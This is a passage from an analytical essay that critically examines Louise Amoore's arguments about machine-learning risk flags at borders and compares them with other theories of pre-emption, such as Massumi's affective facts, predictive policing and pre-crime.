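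Amoore argues that a second kind of recognition took place behind the first. Three years earlier, Majeed had written an open letter to Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. In it she described herself as an activist and a feminist, and said her mission was to "use my life" to undo hatred. Amoore suggests that text analysis software could combine "Muslim" with "use my life" to produce a sign of danger.

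This is Amoore's interpretation, and she cites no evidence that the Sri Lankan police, or anyone else, ran the letter through such software. A false match between two faces is enough to explain everything she reports. Her reading shows how a state might use a person's published words against them, but it cannot show that a deep border was involved in this case.

### The Rohingya records

Amoore takes the facts of her second case from Human Rights Watch. The UN refugee agency, UNHCR, registered Rohingya people who had fled genocide in Myanmar to the camps of Cox's Bazar in Bangladesh. It collected their facial images, thumbprints and personal details, and issued a smart card that they needed to obtain aid. One refugee told Human Rights Watch that refusing had not seemed possible because of the card. UNHCR shared the data with the government of Bangladesh, which sent the records of 830,000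 people to the government of Myanmar so that it could assess who was eligible to return. Many people then left the camp and went into hiding.

The case is an excellent example of foreclosure, the closing off of a claim before anyone can make it. Refugees who might have sought protection from Myanmar found that Myanmar already had their names and faces. But a government can do this with an ordinary list. The records identified individuals and could reach Myanmar without machine learning. Amoore accepts that the harms of the biometric border are "in abundance here".

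Her argument that the case goes further rests on other UNHCR projects. She writes that the agency kept using the Cox's Bazar data for exploratory analysis, and that researchers simulated the movement of people through the camp during the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers often write the rules for such simulations themselves, so this one may not have used deep learning. In 2017 UNHCR and UN Global Pulse, the UN's data innovation office, built a model to measure feeling towards refugees on social media after terrorist attacks in Europe. They found that simple categories, such as racist and not racist, worked best.

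That last project did use machine learning, but Amoore does not report that any refugee lost protection because of it. The documented harm came from sharing records, and the documented use of machine learning was elsewhere in the same organisation. The store of data connects the two and raises a more modest worry, that people who gave their details to get food have little say over which models those details later help to train.

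### Working backwards from a target

In *Machine learning political orders*, Amoore argues that machine learning reverses the usual order of politics. People ordinarily dispute what a problem is before considering solutions, whereas engineers begin with the output they want and adjust the model's weights until it gets close. She suggests that a government could do the same by starting from an immigration target and treating everything else about immigration as a setting to adjust.

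A model is trained on an outcome for each past case, such as whether a visitor overstayed, and not on a national total. A department can use the total afterwards to set the threshold for refusal. If it wants to refuse 10,000 of 100,000 applicants, it can rank them by score and refuse the top tenth, whether or not those people are likely to overstay. This is close to what Amoore fears, because the quota then determines who counts as a risk. A department could do the same with a written points table, though a learned score may make the quota harder for applicants to notice.

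Her main British example is a Home Office tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, using nationality as one input. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaigning charity, challenged the tool in 2020, and the department agreed to stop using nationality in it. Amoore warns that this may have changed little, because a model can form similar groups from travel patterns or time spent outside the UK. Learned models do have this problem, and it is important to the argument about discrimination, but neither of her articles shows that the visa tool was a learned model. A list of nationalities and some simple scoring would also give three colours. In that case, removing nationality could have materially changed the results, as Amoore herself says of written rules.

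### Generative models

The models in these examples attach a label or a score to a case. A generative model learns the overall pattern of its training data well enough to produce new examples, such as text or images. Amoore, Campolo and colleagues (2024) ask in *A world model* how governing changes when officials start to use such systems. Their security example is a demonstration by Palantir, an American software company that works for armies and border agencies. In it, an operator monitoring Eastern Europe receives an alert about unusual military activity and asks a language model for three courses of action. The model suggests an air strike, long-range artillery or a tactical team.

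Amoore and colleagues object that the list excludes other decisions, and ask what a model would have to learn before it recommended de-escalation. A good part of the answer is in the prompt, where the operator asked for three ways "to target this enemy equipment". A human staff officer given that order would probably have left out diplomacy too. The criticism applies better to the people who designed the demonstration, because they had decided to target the equipment before the model produced any output. Amoore and colleagues write that the platform is extending into border control and asylum decisions, where an officer might similarly ask for grounds to refuse a claim and receive only those.

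They also discuss latent space, the compressed representation in which a model stores what it has learned about its data. In 2023 the Home Office invited developers to a three-day event to find ways of using AI on the backlog of asylum claims. One attraction was a database of thousands of hours of past interviews, in which a model might identify trends. Amoore and her co-authors fear that compression would turn accounts of torture into hidden tendencies that influence later decisions, and that a model could infer nationality even if nobody entered it. They acknowledge that they cannot observe what happens in such a system, so they rely on an experiment with GPT-3, an early large language model. After the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model completed "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

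The experiment shows that a model can work out from two examples that nationality is the subject. It is weaker evidence about asylum seekers, because Curie is famous and her nationality appears in many texts. For an unknown applicant, a model would have to infer nationality from clues such as a name, a language or a route. It may well be able to, and researchers could test this by removing nationality from real case files and measuring how often a model recovers it.

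The part of the article most relevant to border practice is about zero-shot prompting, which means giving a model a task without examples. An older immigration model learned from a set of past cases, and critics could demand to see that set and look for bias in it. An official using a language model can just describe the task, so there may be no immigration dataset to inspect, only an instruction and a very large general model. But the instruction is in ordinary language, and an agency could publish it. Prompting therefore brings back a written criterion that people can read and dispute, which the deep border was supposed to have abolished, although how the model applies the criterion remains obscure.

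Amoore and colleagues admit that there are many gaps between the political logic they describe and what the systems can do, and that taking the technology so seriously risks adding to the hype. The models have improved greatly since 2024, which closes some of those gaps but does not show whether or how asylum officers use them.

### After a system fails

Amoore takes no comfort when one of these systems breaks down. She considers iBorderCtrl, which was meant to detect travellers' emotions at the EU's external border, absurd, but writes that even such systems "leave an indelible residue in what a border can be", including after agencies stop using them. Engineers can always add a layer or change the target, so one system's failure does not limit the idea. In the 2022 article she says that for something to function "it no longer needs to work as such".

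She extends the point to trials. South Wales Police began trying out live facial recognition in 2017 and scanned Ed Bridges twice, once while he was Christmas shopping and once at a protest outside an arms fair. Bridges won in the Court of Appeal in 2020. Amoore describes the trial as indefinite because, she says, the model keeps modifying itself in response to the people it scans. This conflates changing a threshold with changing the model. Officers who change a threshold alter who gets stopped, but the network's weights stay the same unless engineers retrain it, and the expert evidence she quotes was about thresholds. Her description fits the police better than the software, because a force can call a system a trial for years and so delay having to show that it works.

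The claim about residue is harder to assess, partly because Amoore says she is not describing cause and effect. She says that computer science and the state "resonate", each strengthening the other's way of thinking. If adopting a system is taken as evidence that the deep border is spreading, and withdrawing one as evidence that it survives in another form, then nothing agencies do could be evidence against her claim.

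The claim can be tested, though, because ideas that change what officials do should affect budgets, tenders and later designs. It would gain support if a later project reused iBorderCtrl's data, staff or specifications, or if officials cited its trial as a reason to hold another. A system that ended without any such effects would count against it, as would a legal limit on a whole class of systems that agencies then obeyed. A possible example of such a limit is the 2022 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice barred self-learning systems for screening booking data. Amoore does not follow iBorderCtrl far enough to show whether it influenced later projects.

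The e-Borders record partly supports Amoore, since Semaphore shows that a trial can become permanent. But officers were still using Semaphore. To support her stronger claim, Amoore would need an example of a system that officials switched off but whose way of sorting people reappeared in the next one.

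## Amoore's ethical argument: decision, doubt and closed futures

Amoore's ethical objection to risk flags would apply even to a flag that picked out smugglers every time. It concerns what officials do when they act on a flag, and what the people they stop can no longer do. She develops it at the end of *Data derivatives*, in the last chapter of *The Politics of Possibility*, in a 2019 article about doubt, and in her book on machine learning, *Cloud Ethics* (2020). She does not set it out in steps, but they are roughly these:

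1. A risk flag reduces many possible accounts of a traveller, and many choices by designers, to a single output on which an officer can act.
2. A person who only applies a rule does not make a decision, because a responsible decision has to go beyond what the person knows.
3. An officer who stops someone because the screen is red only applies a rule, so nobody at the desk takes responsibility for the stop.
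4. Politics depends on people's ability to make claims and form associations that nobody anticipated.
5. A system that acts on attributes learned from past data can prevent such claims before anyone makes them.
6. It is wrong to hide a decision for which somebody should answer, and wrong to close off people's claims in advance.
7. Agencies that govern by risk flags therefore do wrong even when the flags are accurate.

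Amoore's claims about responsibility and politics are separable. Someone could think that officers should be accountable for the stops they make without believing that a baggage search closes off anyone's political future.

### Applying a rule and making a decision

The idea that following a rule is not deciding comes from the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. In *Force of Law* (1992), he distinguishes law, a system of rules that courts can apply predictably, from justice, which a court owes to a particular person whose case is never quite like another. A judge who only applies the rule to the facts may reach a legal result, but Derrida would not call that judge just, because a calculating machine could do the same. A just judge follows the law and also decides afresh whether it should apply to this case, as if inventing it again. Derrida describes such a decision as "both regulated and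 without regulation".

Derrida uses "the undecidable" for what the judge must go through when rules and knowledge can't settle a case and the judge must still choose. He adds that nobody can ever certify that a decision was just, or even that someone really decided rather than followed a hidden rule.

Amoore applies this to the border, arguing that an officer who reads what to do off the screen has not decided anything and is responding rather than taking responsibility. She thinks the offline team still makes decisions when it chooses which details to combine.

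Suppose an officer sees a red flag for a traveller whose one-way ticket somebody else bought three days earlier. If the officer searches the traveller only because of the flag, as they would anyone flagged, the officer is applying a rule. The traveller may reply, in words Amoore imagines, "it is me but that is not why I am here", but the reply doesn't change the procedure. A more thoughtful officer might ask what the rule is for, notice the traveller's crutches, remember that smugglers can use crutches too, and then search the bag or wave the traveller through. That officer could be mistaken, but has judged whether the rule should apply to this person and would have to defend that judgement.

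Derrida's contrast may be too sharp. Elsewhere Derrida argues that a responsible person must act on knowledge, yet is not responsible if knowledge settles the matter. Philosophical Eggs calls this a false dilemma in the blog post *Derrida's Aporia of Responsibility*. Knowledge usually narrows a choice without settling it. An officer who knows that two in a hundred searches prompted by a rule find something still has to choose whether to open this bag.

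Amoore's version is harder to defend against this criticism than *Force of Law* is. She writes that a real decision can proceed only "without recourse to" what the flags and scores project, and quotes a later interview in which Derrida speaks of deciding "independently from knowledge". In *Force of Law*, however, Derrida says a decision ought to begin with learning, reading and interpreting the rule, and even with calculating. By this account an officer may consult the flag, and probably should, provided they do not stop there.

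Either version has to account for how rules protect travellers from officers. An officer who is free to go beyond the rules may judge people by accent or skin colour, which is why European Commission officials preferred written criteria. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jacques Derrida (1930—2004)* adds to this worry. It reports that Derrida came to give up the link between responsibility and conduct that a person can justify publicly, but a traveller searched for no good reason wants a public justification.

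The best reply is that Derrida does not favour whim, since he rejects the judge who improvises and ignores all rules as firmly as the judge who calculates. Rules can also make prejudice systematic, as when the Semaphore team wrote British citizens of Pakistani origin into its rules. But neither point helps the traveller. If nobody can tell from outside whether an officer judged afresh, a prejudiced officer can always claim to have done so. The objection therefore holds to the extent that agencies still need written rules, recorded reasons and appeals, which a philosophy of decision cannot replace.

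### How an uncertain model gives a definite answer

In *Doubt and the Algorithm* (2019), Amoore explains how a system full of uncertainty can produce an instruction that shows no sign of it. One computer scientist told her that he "plays with" his neural networks for border control. He takes a model to the uniformed operations team in the next building, compares its scores with the target, adjusts some of the weights and sees how the scores change.

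A much simpler model than his can show what she means. Suppose it adds up weights for the details in a booking and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)). The agency flags anyone who scores above 0.6. Two versions of the model, which differ in one weight, assess the same traveller, who booked late on a ticket somebody else paid for.

| Invented figures | Version A | Version B |
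|---|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Weight for payment by a third party | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Weight for late booking | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Score | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| What the officer sees | Red flag | No flag |

Both versions might do equally well on past travellers. A real network can have millions of weights, and so very many alternative settings. An officer who sees the red flag doesn't know that another reasonable setting would have let this person through. This is what Amoore means when she writes that the output places a decision "beyond doubt".

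She blames the structure of neural networks, which have to output a single number. But a score of 0.65 still indicates doubt. The doubt disappears when the agency turns the score into a colour. The agency could instead show officers the score, or the range of scores from several versions of the model. Amoore could answer that a range indicates doubt only about whether the traveller fits a category, not about the category itself or the labelled past cases that define it, which computer scientists call the "ground truth".

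Her main historical example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA had put the chance of such a failure at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission of inquiry, asked people who had worked on the components to write their own estimates on slips of paper. Those who worked on the rubber seals wrote 1 in 25, and those on the engines wrote 1 in 200. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the seals had warned against flying below 53°F, and the temperature at launch was 28°F. NASA's managers set the warning aside because they considered the evidence on temperature incomplete. They were also reassured that none of the 24 earlier flights had lost a shuttle.

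Amoore thinks Feynman used the slips to bring back doubts that the overall figure had removed, not to correct it. He seems to have been doing both, since he also argued that NASA's number was wrong by pointing out that it implied 300 years of daily shuttle launches between accidents. The case is good evidence that a single figure can hide what specialists know, but it does not support the view that accuracy doesn't matter. The people who dismissed the engineers' doubts were also managers exercising their judgement.

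### Human review, open code and unbiased data

The most common remedy is to keep a human in the loop, who must approve what the system recommends. Legal duties of human review rely on the same idea. Amoore calls this person "an impossible figure", because no officer can examine the weights and thresholds behind a flag. She also doubts that the reviewer is independent of the machine. She told Woznicki about an experienced surgeon who no longer distinguished her own abilities from those of her surgical robot. An officer who has worked with flags for years may likewise have learned to see travellers in the system's categories.

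In the same interview, Amoore explains why a human decision can still matter. Judges and border guards are fallible, and she values their acknowledgement that they decide "in the dark" and may be wrong. A system sold as "decision support" weakens this awareness because it seems to have already resolved the difficulty.

Amoore overstates how much a reviewer must understand about an algorithm to question its output. A doctor can doubt a blood test without following the chemistry if the patient looks well and the other results are normal. A border officer can likewise overrule a flag after a conversation and a look at the passport. But Amoore is right that human review is empty unless the officer has information that does not come from the flag, time to consider it, and managers who will accept an occasional wrong release.

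Amoore objects to opening the code because, she argues, the harm is not in it. The source code of a learned model mostly describes how to train it. The model's behaviour depends on weights that come from other people's data and from adjustments by many designers, so no single author can explain the result. She adds, following the philosopher Judith Butler, that people cannot give a complete account of their own actions either.

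This is a good reason not to expect one document to settle who is responsible, but it gives little reason to oppose more ordinary kinds of disclosure. A regulator who knows the threshold, the source of the past cases and the hit rate can criticise a system without tracing any of its weights. Amoore partly agrees. In a review forum on her book, organised by Dwyer and O'Grady, she describes the public registers of algorithms in Helsinki and Amsterdam as important but insufficient.

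She is also sceptical of plans to remove bias. Engineers can change a model's assumptions about which differences between examples matter, but a model cannot learn without any. Bias in this technical sense is unavoidable, but that does not mean every model must treat some racial group unfairly. Whether better data would reduce such unfairness is a separate dispute.

### Partial accounts

Instead of a full explanation, Amoore wants people to treat an output as a partial account, one of several that were possible. She imagines a face-matching program that cannot read faces in 14 per cent of cases because of the lighting, and a model whose idea of normal comes entirely from its training data. In practice, a person has to discover these limits and report them, although Amoore writes as if the programs could do so themselves. She also asks whether today's software designers could write down the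 chance that their own component will fail, as the people who worked on the shuttle did, and how such estimates could account for the effects of algorithms on one another.

At a border, a partial account could be simple. In the invented example of the ski routes, the flag might have come with a note that the rule used three booking details and that 98 of every 100 people it flagged were of no interest to the authorities. Amoore does not propose such a note, but it would serve her purpose and be easy to provide.

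Amoore expects doubt to be risky for those who express it. Feynman refused to put his name to a recommendation that praised NASA, and his own findings appeared only as an appendix to the commission's report. She sees a similar pressure in counter-terrorism, where anyone who questions a model for identifying high-risk people seems to be questioning the promise of safety. After the 2017 attacks in Manchester and London, an official review by the lawyer David Anderson called, in her account, for a more effective algorithm to identify such people among 20,000 closed "subjects of interest".

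An agency cannot use Amoore's argument to decide whom to check. A software consultant said to Amoore, "Let's say I have one thousand border staff", and that many officers can search only a small share of passengers. If every score is doubtful, doubt is no reason to search one passenger rather than another. Ted Dunning and Ellen Friedman, whose guide to machine learning Amoore quotes, describe a trade-off between finding everything unusual and getting alarms at a rate that staff can handle.

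Amoore could use that advice in a reply. If the threshold depends partly on how many staff are available, so does a red flag, and the same traveller might have passed through at a quieter or busier desk. An officer who knows this has reason to treat the traveller as someone who ranked high on a list rather than as a suspect. The officer's doubt can then guide what happens after selection, since odds that justify a polite bag search would hardly justify a night in detention or a refusal of entry.

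The objection still holds for selecting passengers. An agency could choose at random, which would imply nothing about any of them, but in the ski-route example even the uncorrected rule did far better than random searches would have. Amoore does not offer another way to choose passengers.

Emily Gilbert, a geographer who took part in the forum, worries that focusing on the opacity of algorithms may distract from what they do to people. Armies know that algorithms are complex and partial, and Gilbert suspects that this knowledge leads armies to invest more in them. Another participant, Pip Thornton, doubts that anyone can resist the sorting of people by their data while whole industries profit from it.

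Amoore replies in the forum that partial accounts give people more places to demand answers. When Amazon suspended police use of its facial recognition software, for instance, she wanted people to ask which similar ways of recognising people would spread in its place. That question is sensible, but someone whom officers have wrongly detained needs to know whom to sue, and a long list of contributors makes it easier for each to blame the others. Gilbert's objection stands unless one body, presumably the agency, answers for the result however many people and programs contributed to it.

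### Claims that nobody anticipated

The other half of the argument concerns foreclosure, which Amoore says happens in two ways. A system reduces several potential outcomes to one output that appears to settle a political difficulty. It also acts on people's attributes in advance, which can stop those people from making a claim at all.

The last chapter of *The Politics of Possibility*, "On a Potential Politics", distinguishes possibilities from potentiality. Possibilities are futures that an analyst can list and weigh, such as smuggling or overstaying, while potentiality is people's capacity to do something nobody has listed. A reading group, whose notes appeared online as *Amoore, 'Politics of Possibility', Chapter 6* (2015), asked why calculation could not capture all potentiality. In 2018 Amoore said that the book had relied on potentiality exceeding calculation, and that she now worried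 potentiality was under threat.

It is hard to see how software could threaten a capacity that always escapes it. Amoore's example from Baltimore suggests an answer. After Freddie Gray died in 2015 from an injury in police custody, machine learning systems "detected hints of unrest" among African American residents. Police arrested people over their social media posts, and officials kept high school students off buses to a protest, which left the students as capable of protesting as before but unable to get there.

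Existing rights explain much of what was wrong in Baltimore. If police stop people from joining a peaceful protest, they violate freedom of assembly whether they learned of it from software or a leaflet. Amoore is more concerned with claims that no right yet covers, and her argument is strongest there. An asylum seeker may have fled a kind of persecution that no tribunal has recognised. A model trained on past decisions has no example of such a claim succeeding, so it will probably give the claim a low score. If the department quickly refuses low-scoring cases and few applicants can appeal, no tribunal hears the new argument, and the next model is trained on data in which the argument has still never succeeded. Human officials rely on precedent too, but an applicant can try to persuade an official that the precedent is wrong.

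States also have good reason to close off some futures, such as the bombing of an aircraft. Amoore acknowledges that threats exist, but gives no test for distinguishing futures that a state may prevent from those it must leave open. Her emphasis on political claims suggests asking whether an intervention silences such a claim. The officers who opened the suitcase at Manchester stopped a delivery of heroin without silencing anyone's claim. The objection that scores close off futures is therefore strong in asylum, visa and protest cases, but weak for most customs searches.

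### Administration by rule

The argument may count against far more than algorithms. If a country pays pensions from the age of 66, an official who turns away a 60-year-old is only applying a rule, but few people would think this wrong. They would be more likely to object if the official decided case by case and paid some 60-year-olds but not others. Laws also close off futures in advance, and some, such as a ban on heroin, are meant to.

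Amoore says that she is not proposing "some form of humanist project of proper ethical judgement", so she presumably does not want every clerk to agonise over every form. Derrida again provides the better reply. In *Force of Law* he argues that justice needs enforceable rules, but he criticises the belief that following them is enough. A pension age also differs from a risk flag. Legislators set it in public, everyone can find out what it is, and people who think it unfair can campaign to change it. The rule behind a flag is secret, may change between one journey and the next, and may depend on what strangers have done.

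This answers the objection but narrows the argument, because applying a rule is now wrong only when people cannot know or contest it. Publishing the rules would remove much of that wrong, so transparency is a better remedy than Amoore allows. It would not help the asylum seeker with a new kind of claim, because a fully published model would still give the claim a low score.

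## Other theories of pre-emption

Amoore claims that a risk flag can close off a future, but other theorists of pre-emption describe the effects of early intervention differently. Some think agencies predict the future, while others think agencies imagine it or help to produce it. They also disagree about whether the causes of crime and terrorism still matter to these agencies, and about who or what the systems act on.

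### Threats that need never occur

In May 2005 the authorities closed Montreal airport because of white powder. People in decontamination suits arrived, police controlled the crowd, and the closure affected distant airports with flights due to land there. A day later the powder turned out to be flour.

Massumi's *The Future Birth of the Affective Fact* uses the case to explain how pre-emption works. The authorities feared that an attack would cause panic and disruption, and their alarm caused both. "Preemption does not prevent, it effects," Massumi writes. News reports kept calling the incident a "toxic substance alert", and Massumi argues that people who hear such a name often enough may come to believe there was a poison. Massumi calls this an affective fact, a danger people have felt so strongly that they treat it as real. On this account, the Bush administration relied on the same effect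 when its repeated statements persuaded most Americans that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

Massumi concludes that a government that pre-empts never has to worry about being wrong. One reason, he writes in *National Enterprise Emergency* (2009), is that "a negative can never be proven" where threats seem to be everywhere. Counter-terrorism agencies investigated forest fires in Greece in 2007 because nobody could rule out arson. A long quiet period doesn't reassure people either, since they may conclude that the next attack is overdue. After searchers found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, George W. Bush argued in 2004 that the invasion had still been right because Iraq had been capable of making such weapons. That argument was much harder to refute than the original one because it no longer depended on what Iraq possessed.

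Amoore draws on Massumi, but she studies software and the people who tune it, whereas he studies alarms, presidents and public feeling. The e-Borders designers revised a rule when it kept flagging skiers. Massumi's account has no equivalent, because in it fear has its effect whether or not the alarm was correct.

Massumi's *Ontopower* (2015) expands the argument into a theory of a new kind of power that brings things into being. In this theory, deterrence and prevention assume that officials can assess a threat and identify its causes, whereas pre-emption starts from an uncertainty that no investigation would remove. Philipp Kender, reviewing the book in *Society and Space*, suspects that Massumi has taken the Bush administration's rhetoric at face value and made too much of a convenient excuse for war.

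The Montreal case partly supports Kender's doubt. Officials there had a real powder that might have been dangerous, which makes the closure a precaution, and they settled the matter within a day. Massumi also writes that no one was annoyed, but quotes no passengers. Massumi (2025), in *Preemption Today*, finds the same logic in Chinese policing, North American talk about safety, conspiracy thinking in Donald Trump's movement and machine learning. A concept this broad explains less about each case. Engineers who train a model, for example, measure its errors and try to reduce them, which hardly fits a logic in which nobody can be wrong.

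### What a quiet decade can prove

Still, Massumi is right that the absence of an attack can support opposite conclusions. An official can say that the programme worked, and a critic can say that nobody was planning anything. The outcome does little to settle the disagreement. If attacks came at random, at an average of one a decade without intervention, there would be about a 37% chance of a decade with no attack even if the programme had no effect.

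| Invented situation | Chance of a decade without an attack |
|---|---|
| Nobody is planning attacks | 100% |
| The threat is real and the programme stops no attacks | 37% |
| The threat is real and the programme stops half of them | 61% |
| The threat is real and the programme stops all of them | 100% |

We would expect a decade without attacks both if a pre-emptive programme stopped every attack and if there were none to stop. Such a decade is less likely if the threat was real and the programme only partly effective.

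But a claim of pre-emption could be refuted. An attack would rule out the first and last situations in the table. Officials may also have evidence that does not depend on the outcome, such as explosives in a suspect's flat. Massumi's argument still holds in the narrower form that officials cannot learn much about how well a programme works from the absence of something rare.

When a harm is frequent, comparison groups can show whether prevention worked or was unnecessary. Suppose a police force randomly chooses half of its districts for extra patrols, and over a year those districts have 1,800 burglaries while the others have 2,000. If the patrols made no difference and burglaries were independent of one another, chance would typically produce a gap of about 60, so a gap of 200 would be very unlikely. The districts without extra patrols indicate roughly what would have happened without the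 patrols, which nobody can observe for a single averted attack. If both halves had 2,000 burglaries, the force would have good reason to think the patrols were achieving little.

Researchers made a similar comparison for PredPol, a place-based system used in Los Angeles. They estimated that patrols in places chosen by the software led to 4.3 fewer crimes a week, a fall of 7.4 per cent, compared with about two fewer when people chose the places. Controlled trials are part of the case for risk targeting, but this estimate already shows that a claim to have pre-empted crime can be tested and fail, because the estimated effect could have been zero. *To Preempt a Thief* (Andrejevic, 2017) quotes these figures, but its objection would apply even to software that worked.

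### Policing without causes

Mark Andrejevic, a media scholar, contrasts pre-emption with efforts to change the conditions that lead people to commit crimes. The standard success story of predictive policing comes from Santa Cruz, California. An officer eating lunch in a patrol car, in a car park that the software had listed for that shift, caught two women trying to break into cars. The officer could stop the thefts without knowing why the women were stealing.

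PredPol's designers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. In simplified form, it works like this:

**expected crimes this week = background rate + a boost from each recent crime nearby, fading with time**

For a street that normally has 0.1 burglaries a week, the model might add 0.2 for a burglary last week and 0.05 for one a month ago, predicting 0.35 burglaries this week. The calculation does not include motives, wages or schools. Jeff Brantingham, an anthropologist who helped to develop the system, has said that in a sense crime is "just a physical process". Andrejevic objects that this treats people as a natural force, like an earthquake, though people can reflect on what they do. A rival system, HunchLab, also uses the phases of the moon and the dates of home games. Its data showed fewer serious assaults in Chicago on windy days, and a police force can act on that pattern without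 knowing the reason for it.

This also changes the purpose of surveillance. Foucault's example of discipline was the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's plan for a prison where inmates behave well because an unseen guard might be watching. Such surveillance can be partial, but the inmates must know about it. Andrejevic argues that pre-emptive surveillance can be secret but must be complete, since nobody knows in advance which data will matter. Gus Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said the agency tries to "collect everything and hang on to it forever". The designers Amoore interviewed, however, said they threw data away. Amoore therefore sees the danger in what is inferred from data, while Andrejevic also sees danger in collecting it.

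Andrejevic fears a spiral in which police do not address the causes of crime, crime continues, and the response is always more surveillance. One piece of evidence is that a federal grant programme supporting community crime prevention ended in 2004 and was replaced by one that concentrated on equipment and training. But Congress made that change years before police forces bought systems such as PredPol, so the software cannot have caused it, though the change may reflect the same attitude.

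The software also reflects causes to some extent. Criminologists have found that burglars tend to return to places they know, which is one reason the aftershock model works. A city could use the same finding to prevent burglaries by fitting better locks in recently burgled houses, while also sending patrols. The choice between the two is therefore political. Andrejevic would probably agree, since his complaint is that talk of imminent threats leaves no time to debate it. *From pre-emption to slowness* (Andrejevic, Dencik and Trere, 2020) reports fieldwork with British police forces which suggests that police work is often slower than such talk implies.

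### People who get no chance to answer

Antoinette Rouvroy, a legal philosopher at the University of Namur in Belgium, asks how profiling affects the person profiled. She and the philosopher Thomas Berns introduced the term "algorithmic governmentality", adapting Foucault's word for how authorities steer conduct. In *Algorithmic Governmentality and the Death of Politics*, Rouvroy (2020) defines it as government through the processing of large data sets rather than through politics, law and social norms.

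A law addresses people who can understand it, break it or challenge it in court. Rouvroy thinks that algorithmic government avoids addressing people this way and instead changes their surroundings and directs their attention. In a seminar talk published with Stiegler as *The Digital Regime of Truth* (2016), she describes alerts that prompt people to react by reflex instead of reflecting. Her example is customs, where automatic detection could replace an officer's own evaluation.

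Rouvroy's clearest case is an insurer that searches online forums for people whose posts suggest that a partner is abusing them. If it sets premiums by individual risk, it will charge these people more for life insurance or refuse to cover them. This is rational in the narrow sense that each customer pays for their own risk, but the insurer would be treating these people as almost dead already and making them pay for being victims. Rouvroy wants the law to protect the difference between what a person could do or suffer and what actually happens.

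Rouvroy and Amoore disagree about norms. Rouvroy and Berns (2013), in *Algorithmic Governmentality and Prospects of Emancipation*, argue that this kind of analysis abandons any relation to "the average" or "the norm". Amoore's mobile norm is still a norm, and the ski routes support her view. Rouvroy also regrets the loss of a person whom the law can address and who can answer back, whereas Amoore doubts that anyone, human or machine, can give a full account of themselves.

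Rouvroy admits that some of her contrasts are caricatures. At an airport, the system usually bypasses the traveller only at the stage of selection. The passenger at Manchester had no say in the alert, but then met officers who could ask questions and open the suitcase. Her description fits better when officials never meet the person, as when a department refuses a visa without an interview.

### Catastrophes and anomalies

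Some sociologists had suggested that terrorism could not be calculated and so could not be managed as a risk. In 2007 Claudia Aradau, a scholar of international politics at King's College London, and Rens van Munster replied that governments had added precaution to their older methods. They identified four principles of precaution: governments tried to reduce risk to zero, planned for the worst case, treated serious and irreversible damage as reason enough to act, and shifted the burden of proof to suspects, who had to show that they were harmless.

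Aradau and van Munster use "precaution" more broadly than Anderson does, to include measures against people whom nobody has linked to a plot. In later work they studied how planners rehearse attacks that have never happened, using imagined scenarios that can guide officials even if nobody can say how likely they are. In Amoore's account, by contrast, flags come from data about ordinary travel. Both accounts describe action under uncertainty, but an exercise about a poisoned water supply does not single out individuals as a flag does.

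In 2018, Aradau and Tobias Blanke, who works on computing and the humanities, examined how intelligence agencies look for anomalies in large data sets. An anomaly may be a data point far from all the others, an unexpected node in a network of contacts, or a sudden spike in activity, such as sixty calls in a day from a phone that usually makes ten. The method does not require a description of a terrorist, which makes it attractive when there are too few past attackers to learn from. But an unusual pattern has no meaning of its own, and its explanation can be innocent, as with the injured skiers.

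Anomaly detection flags people for a different reason than Amoore's deep border does. The traveller at (2.8, 2.8) was rated a high risk because they lay close to other people, whereas an anomaly attracts attention because it lies close to nobody. An agency that used both methods could flag travellers either for resembling a group or for resembling no one.

### Suspicion without an offence

Criminologists discuss similar practices under the name "pre-crime", a word from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*. Lucia Zedner argued in 2007 that criminal justice was shifting from responding to wrongs to managing risks. Jude McCulloch and Dean Wilson developed the idea in 2016, largely from counter-terrorism, where states restrict people because of what they might do. For example, British control orders, which Parliament created in 2005, allowed ministers to confine terrorism suspects to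 their homes for much of the day without a conviction.

Criminal law can act before harm occurs by punishing attempts and conspiracies, but prosecutors must still prove what the defendant did and intended. In pre-crime, suspicion or a score takes the place of that proof.

In Chicago, for example, a police officer came to the door of 22-year-old Robert McDaniel one summer and warned him not to get into trouble because the police were watching. As Andrejevic recounts, McDaniel was reportedly on a computer-generated list of roughly 400 people thought most likely to be involved in violence. Sheehey (2018), in *Algorithmic paranoia*, points out that the city's system did not separate likely victims from likely offenders. The police nevertheless told people with high scores that they would face heavier penalties if they committed crimes.

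McDaniel had no charge to deny and no prospect of a verdict that would clear him, although a warning is milder than a control order and a police force might compare it to a doctor's advice. The police could credit the warning if he stayed out of trouble and the score if they arrested him. Massumi's argument therefore applies to an individual case even where it fails for a whole programme. By comparing people who received warnings with similar people who did not, the police could learn whether warnings reduce shootings, but not whether McDaniel would have shot anyone.

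Sheehey reads McCulloch and Wilson as claiming that predictive policing is detached from past events. Sheehey disagrees, arguing that Chicago's system projected a criminal future from historical crime data, so the past limited what the police could imagine a person doing. Sheehey is right about Chicago, where arrests supplied much of the data. McCulloch and Wilson's view is more plausible for terrorism, where there are few past cases to project from.

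Pre-crime critics agree with Amoore that an accurate flag can still wrong somebody, because a correct forecast is not proof of guilt. But their remedy is more definite than any she offers, because they can ask the state to charge a suspect or leave them alone. This remedy helps less with a baggage search, which does not accuse anyone of a crime and which customs law generally allows without proof of one.

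### Where the accounts disagree

| Account | How agencies treat the future | Do causes matter to them? | Who or what they act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amoore | They infer possible futures from fragments of data | No, correlation is enough | Attributes detached from the traveller |
| Massumi | They help to produce what they fear | No, the threat has not yet formed | An enemy who may not exist, and a frightened public |
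| Andrejevic | They predict it, at short range | No, though police could address them | A whole population and its patterns |
| Rouvroy | They act as if the risk had already come true | No, any signal will do | A profile, in place of a person who can answer |
| Aradau | They imagine the worst case, or search for anomalies | Only partly, as they are uncertain | Potentially everyone, then whoever stands out |
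| Pre-crime | They treat what might happen as grounds for coercion | Less than suspicion does | A suspect who has committed no offence |

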